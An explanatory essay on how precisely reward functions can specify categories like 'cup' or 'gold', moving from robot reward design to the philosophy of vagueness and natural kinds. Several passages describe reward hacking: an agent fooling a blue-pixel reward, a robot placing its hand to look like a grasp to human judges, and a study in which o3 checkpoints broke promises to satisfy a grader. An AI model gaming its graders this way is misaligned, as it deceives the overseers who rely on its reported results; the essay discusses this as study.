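# How precisely reward functions can specify discrete categories and objects in the world

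## Reward functions and the categories they rely on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which designers train a system by scoring what it does. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to the system's behaviour or its results, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The method has been used to train programs that play board games, robots that handle objects, and the language models behind chatbots.

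A reward function for chess is easy to write because the rules of the game already define which positions are won. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to the rest. Few of the things people want done in a kitchen or a hospital come with such rules. Designers who want a robot to fetch diamonds, or a chatbot to avoid harmful replies, have to supply a way to distinguish diamonds or harmful replies from everything else. How precisely it can do so depends partly on the designers' skill and partly on whether the world contains categories with sharp boundaries.

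### A cup on a table

Suppose the designers of a kitchen robot want it to put a cup on the table. The state of the kitchen at any moment includes the position of the cup, the angles of the robot's joints and anything else that affects what happens next. When the robot takes an action, such as closing its gripper, the kitchen passes into a new state. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the simplest treatment, a policy maps states to actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses a more realistic definition, in which the policy maps everything the robot has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action.

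To compare policies, the training algorithm needs a single figure for each, and the usual one is the expected return. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, define it in a form equivalent to

V^π = E^π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

where π is the policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The E stands for an average over everything chance might do, such as a cup slipping. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less: with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return, and after twenty steps about 0.12. Training searches for a policy with a high V^π.

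The simplest reward for the kitchen robot is an indicator function, which has only two values:

r(s) = 1 if a cup is on the table in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The formula leaves most of the specification undone, though it looks complete. It doesn't specify whether a measuring cup, a paper cone, or a teacup with its handle missing counts as a cup. It also doesn't specify whether "on" covers a cup that stands on a saucer, lies on its side, or has its base against the wood while the gripper still holds it. A desk may count as a table if the aim is to have coffee within reach, but not if the aim is to lay the table for dinner. The formula also leaves open how long the cup has to stay there.

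The target category is the type of outcome the designers have in mind, and the membership test is whatever decides in practice whether something belongs to that category. When the test doesn't match the category, the reward in use is only a proxy for one that would express exactly what the designers want. Van Roy thinks this is likely in any complex environment.

A reward value such as 1 or 7 means nothing by itself. As Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, rewards get their meaning from the policies they rank above others. Rewards cannot produce every ranking. Suppose the household wants a cup on the table every morning and every evening, and does not mind which end of the table the robot uses as long as it uses the same end both times. If the reward depends only on the time of day and the end chosen, it cannot express this preference. Left-then-left has to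 beat left-then-right, so "left" needs the higher reward in the evening, but right-then-right has to beat right-then-left, so "right" needs the higher reward in the evening too. Adding the morning cup's position to the state solves this case, but Abel and Ho report a general theorem that in any finite environment of this type, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward function depending only on the current state can express.

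### Formula, classifier, written standard

Membership tests come in three forms. The first is a formula that computes the answer from measured variables. BEHAVIOR, a simulated environment for household tasks, has a formula for "on". According to its documentation page *Object States*, one object is on top of another when the two touch and the second is among the first one's neighbours directly below. This definition is exact, but a householder might judge some cases differently. A cup lying on its side counts as on the table, and so does a cup still in the gripper if it touches the table. A cup on a saucer doesn't count, because it touches only the saucer.

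The formula also depends on an earlier decision about which objects are cups and which are tables. The simulator's makers gave each object a category in advance, a label that real cups don't have. BEHAVIOR's *Noun hierarchy* explains that the categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with some custom entries.

Some reward functions use a trained classifier instead of a formula. People collect examples, label each as a success or a failure, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. For *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers steered a robot through its task by hand and clicked a button when it had finished. They labeled images from those moments 1 and all others 0, so the category depended on the operator's judgment of when the task was done. In *PAKT* (2026), a study of robots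 that assemble small parts, the network gives the current camera image a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This threshold is exact, but the researchers chose it, and it doesn't correspond to any physical feature of a half-inserted peg.

Leike and colleagues see an advantage in learning from examples. Machine learning copes well with concepts that nobody can define, such as the difference between a cat and a dog in a photograph, so designers may be able to teach what they mean without formalising it. The method is weak on cases the examples leave out. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can learn to reach states unlike any in the classifier's training set, where the classifier wrongly outputs "success". Preventing this in advance would require negative examples from the entire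 range of possible states.

Newer classifiers are still less accurate in laboratories and on robots absent from their training data. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On new attempts by a familiar type of robot, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures (guessing gives 50%). Chen also measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It did so 99.3% of the time for the familiar robot and 89.0% of the time for unfamiliar laboratories and robots. Before this training, the same model scored 90.0% on the unfamiliar set, so the training does not seem to have helped there.

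All-or-nothing judgements may also be harder to learn than gradual ones. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained some reward models to output success or failure and others to output how far the robot had got, then trained robot policies on each. Policies trained on the progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own correct reward, while those trained on the learned success-or-failure signal did markedly worse. However, Van Roy gives a small example in which even slight credit for an intermediate stage makes it optimal to stay there forever. A kitchen robot that collected a little reward at every step for holding a cup near the table might never put it down. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by giving one score per attempt.

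A written standard is a text that a person or a model applies case by case. In *OSCAR* (2026), the standard is a single line, "binary = 1 only if the task is fully completed as described", which a model that accepts both images and text applies to 32 frames of video. On 100 clips, half of them successes, the model's labels matched human labels on 78. It passed few failures but rejected about a third of the real successes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) put a similar question to thirteen models about 2,197 robot attempts and found the opposite tendency, with models tending to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The two studies used different videos and models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a phrase like "fully completed" leaves considerable room for interpretation.

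### What the camera shows and what is so

BEHAVIOR's formula uses the cup's true position from the simulator, while a classifier on a real robot uses only a camera image. Whether a reward is computed from the state of the world or from observations can matter more than the wording of the test.

Suppose designers want an agent to seek out blue objects, so they reward it in proportion to the number of blue pixels in its camera image. The agent gets some reward for approaching a blue vase, but it gets more for showing itself a solid blue picture forever, since every pixel is then blue. But in a room with no screen and nothing to hold over the lens, looking at blue objects might be the best the agent can do, and the same reward function would then produce the behavior the designers wanted.

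The underlying problem is that many states of the world produce the same image. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and was rewarded according to people's judgments of what they saw. It learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. The researchers fixed the problem in this case by adding visual cues to the scene. A robot with the cup reward could similarly hold the cup in front of the lens so that it seems to rest on the table behind.

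The relation "on" is difficult to judge because it involves contact, which is hard to see. Navasardyan and colleagues found that their judges were close to perfect when the outcome depended on an object's visible motion, but close to chance when it depended on contact. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact.

A reward based only on the current image also falls to 0 as soon as the robot turns towards the cupboard for a second cup. Memory helps with this, but a robot with memory still has to construct its picture of the kitchen from observations, as Van Roy notes of agents in general. Outside a simulator, a reward "over world states" is therefore in practice a reward over an estimate of those states.

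### Three questions about the cup

Three questions are easily confused: whether the world has a boundary between cups and everything else, whether the specification draws the boundary that the designers intended, and whether the trained system learns the boundary that the specification draws. The answer to any one of them can be no even when the answer to the other two is yes.

Even if a test for cups agrees with its designers about every vessel they are sure of, and a robot has learned the test exactly, borderline cases remain. Suppose a shelf holds forty vessels that change by small steps from an espresso cup to a salad bowl. Somewhere around the twentieth, a competent speaker who has measured the vessel and knows its whole history still cannot say whether it is a cup. More training data will not help with that case, whether or not the word "cup" has a hidden exact boundary there (philosophers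 disagree).

Suppose the shelf holds only one ordinary teacup. The designers want the robot to put it on the table upright, ready for tea, but they have used BEHAVIOR's formula, which also returns 1 for a cup on its side. The robot learns the formula faithfully and drops the cup on the table any way up, because that is quicker than standing it on its base. This failure involves no doubt about what a cup is and no error in learning.

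Suppose the formula is corrected, but in training every cup was red and nothing else was. A policy of carrying red things to the table would get full marks. In a new kitchen, the robot would carry over a tomato and leave the white cup where it is. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The reward function would have given the tomato 0, but training has ended, so the reward no longer changes the policy. Leike and colleagues draw much the same distinction between the alignment of a reward model, which is a trained model whose output serves as the reward, and the alignment of the policy.

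### Reward as a training signal

The tomato example is also evidence against the common practice of calling the reward function the trained system's goal. Some AI safety researchers reject this usage and instead describe reward as an event during training that strengthens whatever computations came just before it. For the kitchen robot, these might amount to "cup in gripper, flat surface below, so lower the arm". Such computations do not refer to reward, and the trained robot need not represent reward at all. Training selects for policies that score well, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanied a high score, such as redness.

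Language models complicate the argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty; the other set reversed the two. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the grader in their documents rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

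So a system can learn to guide its behavior by reward, or at least by the grader's verdict, and in this run the tendency grew with training. The experiment does not distinguish a model that values the verdict for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else. For a robot arm with no representation of its grader, reward still seems better described as a signal that shapes behavior than as a goal.

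## The cloud: whether objects and categories have exact boundaries

The shelf of forty vessels, which change by small steps from an espresso cup to a salad bowl, is a version of a very old puzzle. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The standard example is a heap of grain, and the name, the sorites paradox, comes from the Greek word for heap. For the shelf, the argument runs as follows:

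1. Vessel 1 is a cup.
2. If vessel 1 is a cup, vessel 2 is a cup.
3. If vessel 2 is a cup, vessel 3 is a cup.
4. The same holds for every neighboring pair, up to: if vessel 39 is a cup, vessel 40 is a cup.
5. Therefore vessel 40 is a cup.

The conclusion is false, because vessel 40 is a salad bowl. But the first premise is plainly true, and each of the 39 conditionals also looks true, since an extra millimetre of width doesn't seem enough to stop something being a cup. The argument uses only one simple rule, which infers "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The same reasoning, started from the other end of the shelf, leads to the conclusion that the espresso cup isn't a cup.

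According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs a word and a series ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbors in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end but not at the other. "Bald", "tall", "old" and "blue" can all be used in such an argument. Rejecting a conditional such as "if this vessel is a cup, so is the next" would avoid the paradox, but it would also give "cup" an exact boundary, between those two vessels, that no speaker has ever noticed.

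In an informal version, the forced march, someone takes a competent speaker along the series and demands a verdict on each vessel. The speaker can decline to judge vessel 20, but a reward function that assigns 1 to a cup and 0 to anything else must give every vessel a value, so its output has to change somewhere along the series.

Many cases are doubtful only because of the method used to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not by looking. His mother can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and check whether the result exceeds 30. This method settles some cases but not others. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle, and the sorites paradox relies on such cases. It is easy to mistake other cases for absolute borderline cases. For example,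 a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable.

### How many clouds?

In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger published a different argument, called the problem of the many. A cloud is made of water droplets that thin out gradually towards its edge, though the edge may look sharp from the ground. Many droplets at the margin are neither clearly part of the cloud nor clearly outside it.

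Suppose there are only ten such droplets around a core that clearly belongs to the cloud. Each can be in or out, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different collections of droplets, all of which look and rain like a cloud. If one of them is a cloud, it's hard to see why the other 1,023 aren't, so there are 1,024 clouds where there seemed to be one. If instead none of them counts as a cloud because they all have equally good claims, there is no cloud.

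In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger insists that this is not a sorites. A sorites depends on small differences that add up, whereas many of the candidate clouds do not differ in any way that could matter. Of the 1,024 collections, 252 contain exactly five of the ten doubtful droplets. These can also be equal in mass and volume, so no rule such as "take the largest" will single one out.

The argument also applies to rusty nails, cats with loose hairs, and cups with flaking glaze. If a reward function gives one point per cloud, the philosophical answers to Unger's problem imply different rewards for this sky.

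Unger's answer in 1980 was that there are no clouds, so the reward should be 0. By the same reasoning, a reward for cups should always be 0. Most philosophers think this result refutes the view. Others accept that there are 1,024 clouds and explain that someone who says "there's one cloud" isn't counting every candidate, just as someone who says "there's no beer" isn't counting the beer in the shop. If the reward function counts every candidate, each extra doubtful droplet doubles the reward. Twenty doubtful droplets would give 1,048,576 points, and a ragged cloud would give far more than a compact one.

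Several views lead to a reward of 1. One is Ned Markosian's view that only one of the collections makes up an object, and that nothing explains why it is that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* reports that Terence Horgan finds such unexplained facts incredible.

Lewis (1999) argues in *Many, but almost one* that any two of the candidate clouds share nearly all their droplets, so they are almost identical, and people ordinarily count almost identical things as one. A programmer could copy this by merging any candidates that overlap by more than, say, 95% and counting what remains.

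This works for an isolated cloud, but two clouds joined by a wisp are harder. As Lewis points out, a chain of almost identical things can connect two things that share no parts, so the count may depend on the threshold and on how the program handles chains. Lewis also mentions a house with an attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it aren't almost identical, yet the owner has one house. Dan López de Sa suggests counting only things that don't overlap at all, which gives one house. But three routes to the office count as three even if they all start down the same driveway. No single counting rule seems to cover every noun.

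### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, accept that "cup" has an exact boundary. In their view, one of the 39 conditionals is false, so there is a last cup on the shelf, but nobody can find out which vessel it is. Likewise, exactly one of the 1,024 collections is the cloud. They consider vagueness a form of ignorance and hold that every statement about a borderline case is either true or false.

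Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the last cup is vessel 20, and someone looks at it and correctly calls it a cup. She would have said the same of vessel 21, which looks almost identical, and been wrong. She was therefore right about vessel 20 by luck, so she didn't know it was a cup. People can know that a vessel is a cup only when its near neighbors are cups too, and the last cup is next to a vessel that isn't one.

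The theory keeps ordinary logic, and an argument from betting supports it. Someone who accepts that vessel 1 is a cup and vessel 40 isn't, and who bets against the boundary at each of the 39 gaps, must lose one of the bets if every vessel either is or isn't a cup. So it seems that she should give each gap some small probability of containing the boundary. Critics reply that she can't make sense of the bet. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just passed the threshold of old age.

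The main objection is that nothing seems to determine where the line falls. Nature may settle the boundary of a word such as "gold", but probably not that of "cup", and nobody uses "cup" in a way that separates vessel 20 from vessel 21. Williamson answers that the line depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the word, but in a way too complicated to work out, much as next year's weather depends on the state of the air now. He adds that no other theory lets us calculate meanings from use either.

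The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further objects that speakers are as reluctant to call vessel 20 a cup as they are to call it not a cup. Their usage favors neither description, yet one of the two has to be true. Williamson answers that a description is false unless something makes it true. That would put the line where the doubtful cases begin, wherever that is. This breaks the tie, but it looks more like a convention than a discovery about cups.

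### Lines that nobody has drawn

Lewis thinks there is no hidden fact to discover, because nobody ever decided exactly what "cup" or "cloud" applies to, and it would have been foolish to try. His solution uses supervaluationism, a method Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975.

A sharpening of "cup" is an exact boundary that fits how people use the word. It has to include the clear cups and exclude the clear bowls, and it can't include vessel 22 while leaving out vessel 21. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the last cup may be any vessel from 15 to 25, which allows eleven sharpenings. "Vessel 10 is a cup" is true on all eleven. "Vessel 20 is a cup" is true on six and false on five, so it is neither true nor false. "Some vessel is the last cup" is true on all eleven, although the last cup is a different vessel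 on each.

Each sharpening selects one of the 1,024 collections as the cloud, so "there is exactly one cloud" is true, and a reward of one point per cloud has a definite value of 1. "The seventh doubtful droplet is part of the cloud" is true on 512 sharpenings and false on the other 512. A reward of one point per droplet in the cloud therefore has no definite value, and can range from the number of droplets in the core to ten more than that. Lewis makes the same point about a cat with loose hairs. There is definitely one cat, but whether it includes a particular hair is not settled.

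Many people find it hard to accept that there is a last cup when no vessel is the last cup. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse. Supervaluationists usually add that the claim sounds wrong because people confuse "definitely, there is a last cup" with "there is a vessel that is definitely the last cup".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a problem that J. Robert G. Williams found with this explanation. Nobody hesitates to say that there is definitely a cloud, even though no collection of droplets is definitely the cloud. If people were prone to the confusion, they would resist this claim too. Nicholas Jones replies that supervaluationists should stop appealing to confusion and find another explanation of why the sorites is tempting. They can do so and keep their theory, but it then explains less about the puzzle that made it attractive.

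### Truth by degrees

Perhaps "vessel 20 is a cup" is partly true. Degree theorists give each statement a number between 0, for complete falsehood, and 1, for complete truth. On a standard rule due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if P has degree p and Q has degree q, then

degree of "if P then Q" = min(1, 1 − p + q)

Suppose the degree to which each object is a cup falls evenly along the shelf, from 1 at the espresso cup to 0 at the salad bowl. Each of the 39 steps lowers it by 1/39, so every conditional in the sorites is true to degree of about 0.974. The argument is tempting because each conditional is almost true, but the small losses add up until the conclusion, that the salad bowl is a cup, is true to degree 0.

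The usual rules for combining statements cause trouble. An "and" statement takes the lower of its parts' two degrees, and an "or" statement takes the higher. If vessel 20 is a cup to degree 0.5, then "it is a cup and it is not a cup" also has degree 0.5, though it ought to have degree 0. "It is a cup or a bowl" gets only the higher of its two degrees, though a cautious speaker would say exactly that. Dorothy Edgington's version of the theory avoids this trouble and keeps ordinary logic, because the degrees of the parts don't fix the degree of the compound statement. Other philosophers have since suggested that her degrees behave like probabilities. This seems to answer the objection about compounds well, but it doesn't explain where the numbers come from.

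Degrees help less with the cloud. Peter van Inwagen proposes that one thing can be part of another to a degree such as 0.7, though he applies this to living things because he doesn't believe that clouds exist. Hud Hudson objects that the proposal multiplies the candidates. When each of the ten droplets was either in or out, there were 1,024 candidates. If each droplet can belong to any degree from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many, one for every way of assigning degrees to the ten droplets. Van Inwagen has to deny that the unwanted candidates exist, which brings his view close to Markosian's appeal to unexplained facts.

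### Where does the doubtful stretch begin?

The term "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, which is called higher-order vagueness. If it is hard to find the last cup in a series, it is also hard to find the last definite cup, after which the borderline cases begin. Similarly, twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight starts. Higher-order vagueness creates difficulties for every theory that allows a status between true and false.

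A designer who sorts the shelf into cups, doubtful vessels and bowls draws two exact lines instead of one, and five classes need four. Even with infinitely many degrees, there is a last vessel that is a cup to degree 1, and an exact line at every lower value. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Supervaluationists have the same difficulty, because they need an exact limit on which sharpenings are allowed. In the example above, the last cup can be vessel 25 on some sharpenings but vessel 26 on none, and nothing about the use of "cup" supports that limit.

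Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, shows how the limits could themselves vary. His example, adapted to the shelf, has three sharpenings. The first ends the cups at vessel 20 and allows anything from 18 to 22. The second ends them at 21 and allows 16 to 24, and the third ends them at 23 and allows 14 to 26. The third is admissible by the standards of the second but not by those of the first, even though the first admits the second. A statement can then be definitely true by one standard without being definitely definitely true. The model captures how the doubt spreads, although each of its limits is still an exact number.

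Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Ordinary speakers never mention borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that speakers rarely say "a million million" either, because repeating the word is confusing, even though the phrase makes sense. Degree theorists can say that their numbers are only a model, as a polygon with many sides is a model of a circle. That reply is reasonable in logic, but it helps a reward designer less, because a training algorithm uses every digit of the number it receives.

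### Can an object be vague?

Apart from van Inwagen's proposal about parts, these theories place vagueness in words, thoughts or knowledge. Mount Everest appears to be a counterexample, since the mountain itself has no exact edge. *Can There Be Vague Objects?* (Evans, 1978) argues that the idea of objects themselves being vague is incoherent. Suppose the world itself leaves it indeterminate whether the cloud, *a*, is the same thing as *b*, one of the 1,024 collections of droplets.

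1. It is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*.
2. So *b* has the property of being something that is indeterminately identical to *a*.
3. It is not indeterminate whether *a* is *a*.
4. So *a* lacks that property.
5. If one thing has a property and another lacks it, they are two different things (this is Leibniz's law).
6. So *a* is not *b*.

The conclusion is a definite answer to a question assumed to have none. Evans allowed that an identity statement can be vague when a name in it is vague, but then the vagueness is in the language.

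Priest rejects the fifth step for properties that involve determinacy. In his model, a vague object has a precise version on each sharpening. Two vague objects may share a precise version on one sharpening but not on another, so "*a* is *b*" is true on the first and false on the second. Leibniz's law holds for ordinary properties such as mass but fails for "indeterminately identical to *a*". Logicians had already built systems like this for identities that are true but could have been false.

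Priest also doubts that vague objects have to produce vague identities. Sagarmāthā and Chomolungma are the Nepalese and Tibetan names of Everest. They definitely name the same mountain, even though its edges are unclear.

Lewis grants that a theory of vague objects can be consistent, but he thinks nobody needs one, because unmade decisions about words already explain vagueness. He adds that a vague cat would only join the 1,001 precise candidates for being the cat Tibbles, bringing the total to 1,002. McGinn, by contrast, argues in *Is the World Vague?* that some people really are bald, so baldness must be a property in the world, including its vague edges. But a supervaluationist can also say that some people are bald, since they are bald on every way of making the word precise, so this argument probably won't persuade anyone who agrees with Lewis. *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* accepts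 vague objects but doubts that they cause much of the imprecision in language.

### Nebulosity

David Chapman thinks philosophers of vagueness are working on the wrong problem. He is writing a book about rationality and its limits, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, on his website *Meaningness*, and he calls the cloud-like indefiniteness of things "nebulosity". In *Clouds and eggplants*, on the same site, he says that both the boundaries and the identity of clouds are nebulous, since it may be impossible to say whether two wisps belong to one cloud. Categories are nebulous too, because cirrocumulus shades into cirrus, and so are properties such as shape and color. He thinks even a stainless steel ball looks nebulous under enough magnification, and that nothing outside mathematics and fundamental physics is definitely one thing or another.

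Chapman argues that most of this is not a matter of degree. In his example, Daniel has 10,000 hairs, mostly at the back of his head, while Erika has 8,000 spread over her whole head. Many people would call Daniel mostly bald and say that Erika has thin hair, so counting hairs doesn't even put the two in the right order. Vermilion differs from a central red mainly in hue, and crimson mainly in lightness. Neither is redder until someone decides how much each kind of difference should count, and Chapman thinks that only a practical purpose could justify the decision. This difficulty doesn't show in the shelf example because its vessels form a single series. Real vessels also differ in depth, material, handles and what people drink from them.

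Chapman's other main example is someone who says there is water in the fridge, meaning the water in the cells of an eggplant. There is no gray area between water and non-water here. Chapman says that what counts as water depends on what one wants it for.

A defender of ordinary objects can accept nearly all of these examples and still hold that some things are definitely one thing or another. One defence follows the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that common sense is more certain than the premises of arguments against it. By this reasoning, the claim that there is one cloud in the sky is more plausible than any principle implying that there are none or 1,024. Unger argued for years that there are no rocks, desks or people, but he now treats his own existence as undeniable.

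The eggplant can be handled like the beer. Once it's clear that someone wants a drink, "there's no water in the fridge" is true. The speaker's purpose determines what the sentence means, and its truth then depends on what is in the fridge. Chapman himself says in Meaningness that such questions are usually easy in a specific situation. This reply works less well for redness and cuphood, where someone who knows the purpose may still have to weigh several dimensions against each other. This seems to be the strongest part of his case, and a single scale of degrees doesn't answer it.

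### One number for every state

A reward function has to return a number when vessel 20 is on the table, whichever theory is correct. If it is an indicator function, which returns only 0 or 1, it uses one of the possible exact boundaries for "cup".

For an epistemicist, exactly one such indicator is right, but the designers can't tell whether they have chosen it. They might instead set the reward to their probability that the vessel is a cup. For a supervaluationist, all the admissible indicators are equally good, so the designers have to choose one but can't choose wrongly. Designers can check whether the choice matters by training or evaluating with several of them. If the household owns only vessels 1 to 10 and 35 to 40, all eleven indicators give the same reward in every state, and the vagueness of "cup" has no effect on the robot. If the household owns vessel 20, somebody has to decide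 whether it will do, because the meaning of "cup" won't settle the question.

Degree theorists would give borderline cases a fraction of the reward. This makes the reward smoother, but it replaces an exact line with an exact curve. Suppose one designer's curve gives vessel 20 a reward of 0.6 and another's gives it 0.3. Both curves give a clear cup 1 and rank all forty vessels in the same order. The robot has time to fetch either one clear cup or two vessels like number 20. Ignoring discounting, the two vessels earn 1.2 on the first curve, so the robot leaves the clear cup behind. On the second curve they earn 0.6, so it fetches the cup. Nobody understands "cup" precisely enough to choose between 0.6 and 0.3, because the word has higher-order vagueness, meaning that it lacks an exact curve as well as an exact boundary.

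A reward that combines categories also requires a choice of how to combine their degrees. If a vessel is a cup to degree 0.8 and on the table to degree 0.7, the standard rule for "and" takes the lower value, 0.7, while multiplying gives 0.56. Chapman doubts that such arithmetic is meaningful in general.

Randomizing the reward in borderline cases doesn't help either. Judges also have to rule on such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea of deciding them by a lottery weighted by how close each case comes to a clear one. But a reward that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has the same expected return as a reward that is always 0.6, so the designers still need a curve to set the probabilities. The assembly robots described earlier use a graded score followed by a cut-off at 0.85, which requires both a curve and a cut-off point.

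If vagueness is in the objects themselves, even a perfect description of the kitchen would leave some questions about its contents open, and a reward function that returns one number would settle them anyway. Having a person judge membership doesn't simply restore the flexibility of ordinary speech. The philosopher Diana Raffman holds that competent speakers may stop applying a word at any of several places in a series, and that each stopping place is arbitrary. With two psychologists, she confirmed that speakers who have switched from "blue" to "green" and then turn back along the series go on saying "green" for some patches they had just called blue. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the patches, so a reward computed only from the current state can't reproduce them.

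An arbitrary boundary may do little harm if the robot rarely meets a vessel that is hard to classify, but it matters more when training rewards the robot for seeking out such vessels.

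## Gold, jade and species: whether nature supplies the categories

Chemists have discovered that every gold atom has 79 protons in its nucleus and that no other atom does. Nobody has discovered a comparable boundary between cups and bowls. Philosophers call a category like gold a natural kind, meaning that it reflects a grouping in nature and not only human interests. Designers whose target category is a natural kind may not need to define it, because it might be enough to provide a sample and ask for more of the same.

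### Pointing at gold

According to an older theory, "gold" is short for a description such as "heavy yellow metal". Kant held that anyone who understands the word can know, without investigating, that gold is a yellow metal. Saul Kripke attacked this theory in the 1970s with imaginary cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) sets out. If people discovered that gold was blue and had only looked yellow because of an optical illusion, they would conclude that they had been wrong about its color, not that gold didn't exist. And a metal that looked exactly like gold but had a different atomic number wouldn't be gold. So looking like gold is neither necessary nor sufficient for being gold.

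Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), explains how a sample can replace a description. Suppose someone points at a ring and says "this is gold". Anything else is gold if it is the same substance as the ring, provided that the ring is the same substance as most of what other speakers call gold. It may take centuries of science to find out whether two lumps of metal are the same substance. Putnam imagines a lump that passed every test Archimedes had, but that modern tests easily distinguish from gold. Putnam holds that it was never gold, and that Archimedes would have agreed after seeing the lump behave differently from his other samples, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted.

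Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists knew what water was made of, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had identical thoughts about the liquid. Yet "water" meant H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. Putnam also admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because he relies on people who can tell them apart.

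Designers can rely on experts in the same way. Suppose a robot sorts scrap metal and earns a point for each piece of gold. If the test for gold uses a color camera, polished brass may pass. Replacing the camera with an X-ray analyzer improves the test without changing the target category. As with the kitchen robot's camera, though, gold's 79 protons affect the reward only if the instrument detects them.

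Elements have sharp boundaries, unlike the shelf of vessels. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between. Objects that contain an element are less sharply bounded. An 18-carat gold ring is one quarter other metals, so someone has to decide which alloys count as gold. It is also unclear whether some atoms on the ring's worn surface are part of the ring, just as it is unclear whether some droplets are part of a cloud.

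### Two minerals called jade

Pointing can fail even with minerals. Jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminum, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, have the same unusual texture, and people call both "jade". A buyer who shows a dealer a jadeite bangle and asks for the same substance should get only jadeite, although the dealer sells nephrite as jade too. If the buyer shows one bangle of each, there is no single structure to match. Putnam would say that there are two kinds of jade. He adds that if the samples had many different structures, structure would become irrelevant and surface characteristics would determine what counts as the same substance. Some diseases have turned out to have only symptoms in common across cases, unlike tuberculosis, whose cases share a cause.

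A pure sample isn't enough either, because it belongs to many kinds at once. A diamond is carbon, so a request for "the same element" would let in graphite. The philosopher Nathan Salmon made a related objection to the argument that water must be H₂O. The argument needs the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and no theory of how words refer to things supplies that premise. Putnam half concedes the point. He says two liquids are the same if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. "Water" can mean the pure chemical or whatever is in Lake Michigan. So designers who point at a sample still have to say which of its properties other things should share.

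### Why more examples don't settle it

More samples rule out some categories, but no finite number of samples can leave only one. If the designers label ten of the forty vessels on the shelf, each of the other thirty could still be in or out, so 2³⁰ categories (about 1.07 billion) agree with all ten labels. If the categories also cover vessels that nobody has made yet, the number has no limit.

Nelson Goodman's example from the 1950s makes the problem harder to dismiss. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before a chosen date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit the theory that all emeralds are green and the theory that all emeralds are grue equally well. But if all emeralds are green, the first one dug up in 2030 will be green, and if they are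 all grue, it will be blue.

The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to disqualify it, because "green" can be defined with a date too. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things observed before 2030 and to green things not observed by then. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) points out that green can then be defined from grue and bleen. A thing is green if it is grue and observed before 2030, or if it is bleen and not observed by then. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

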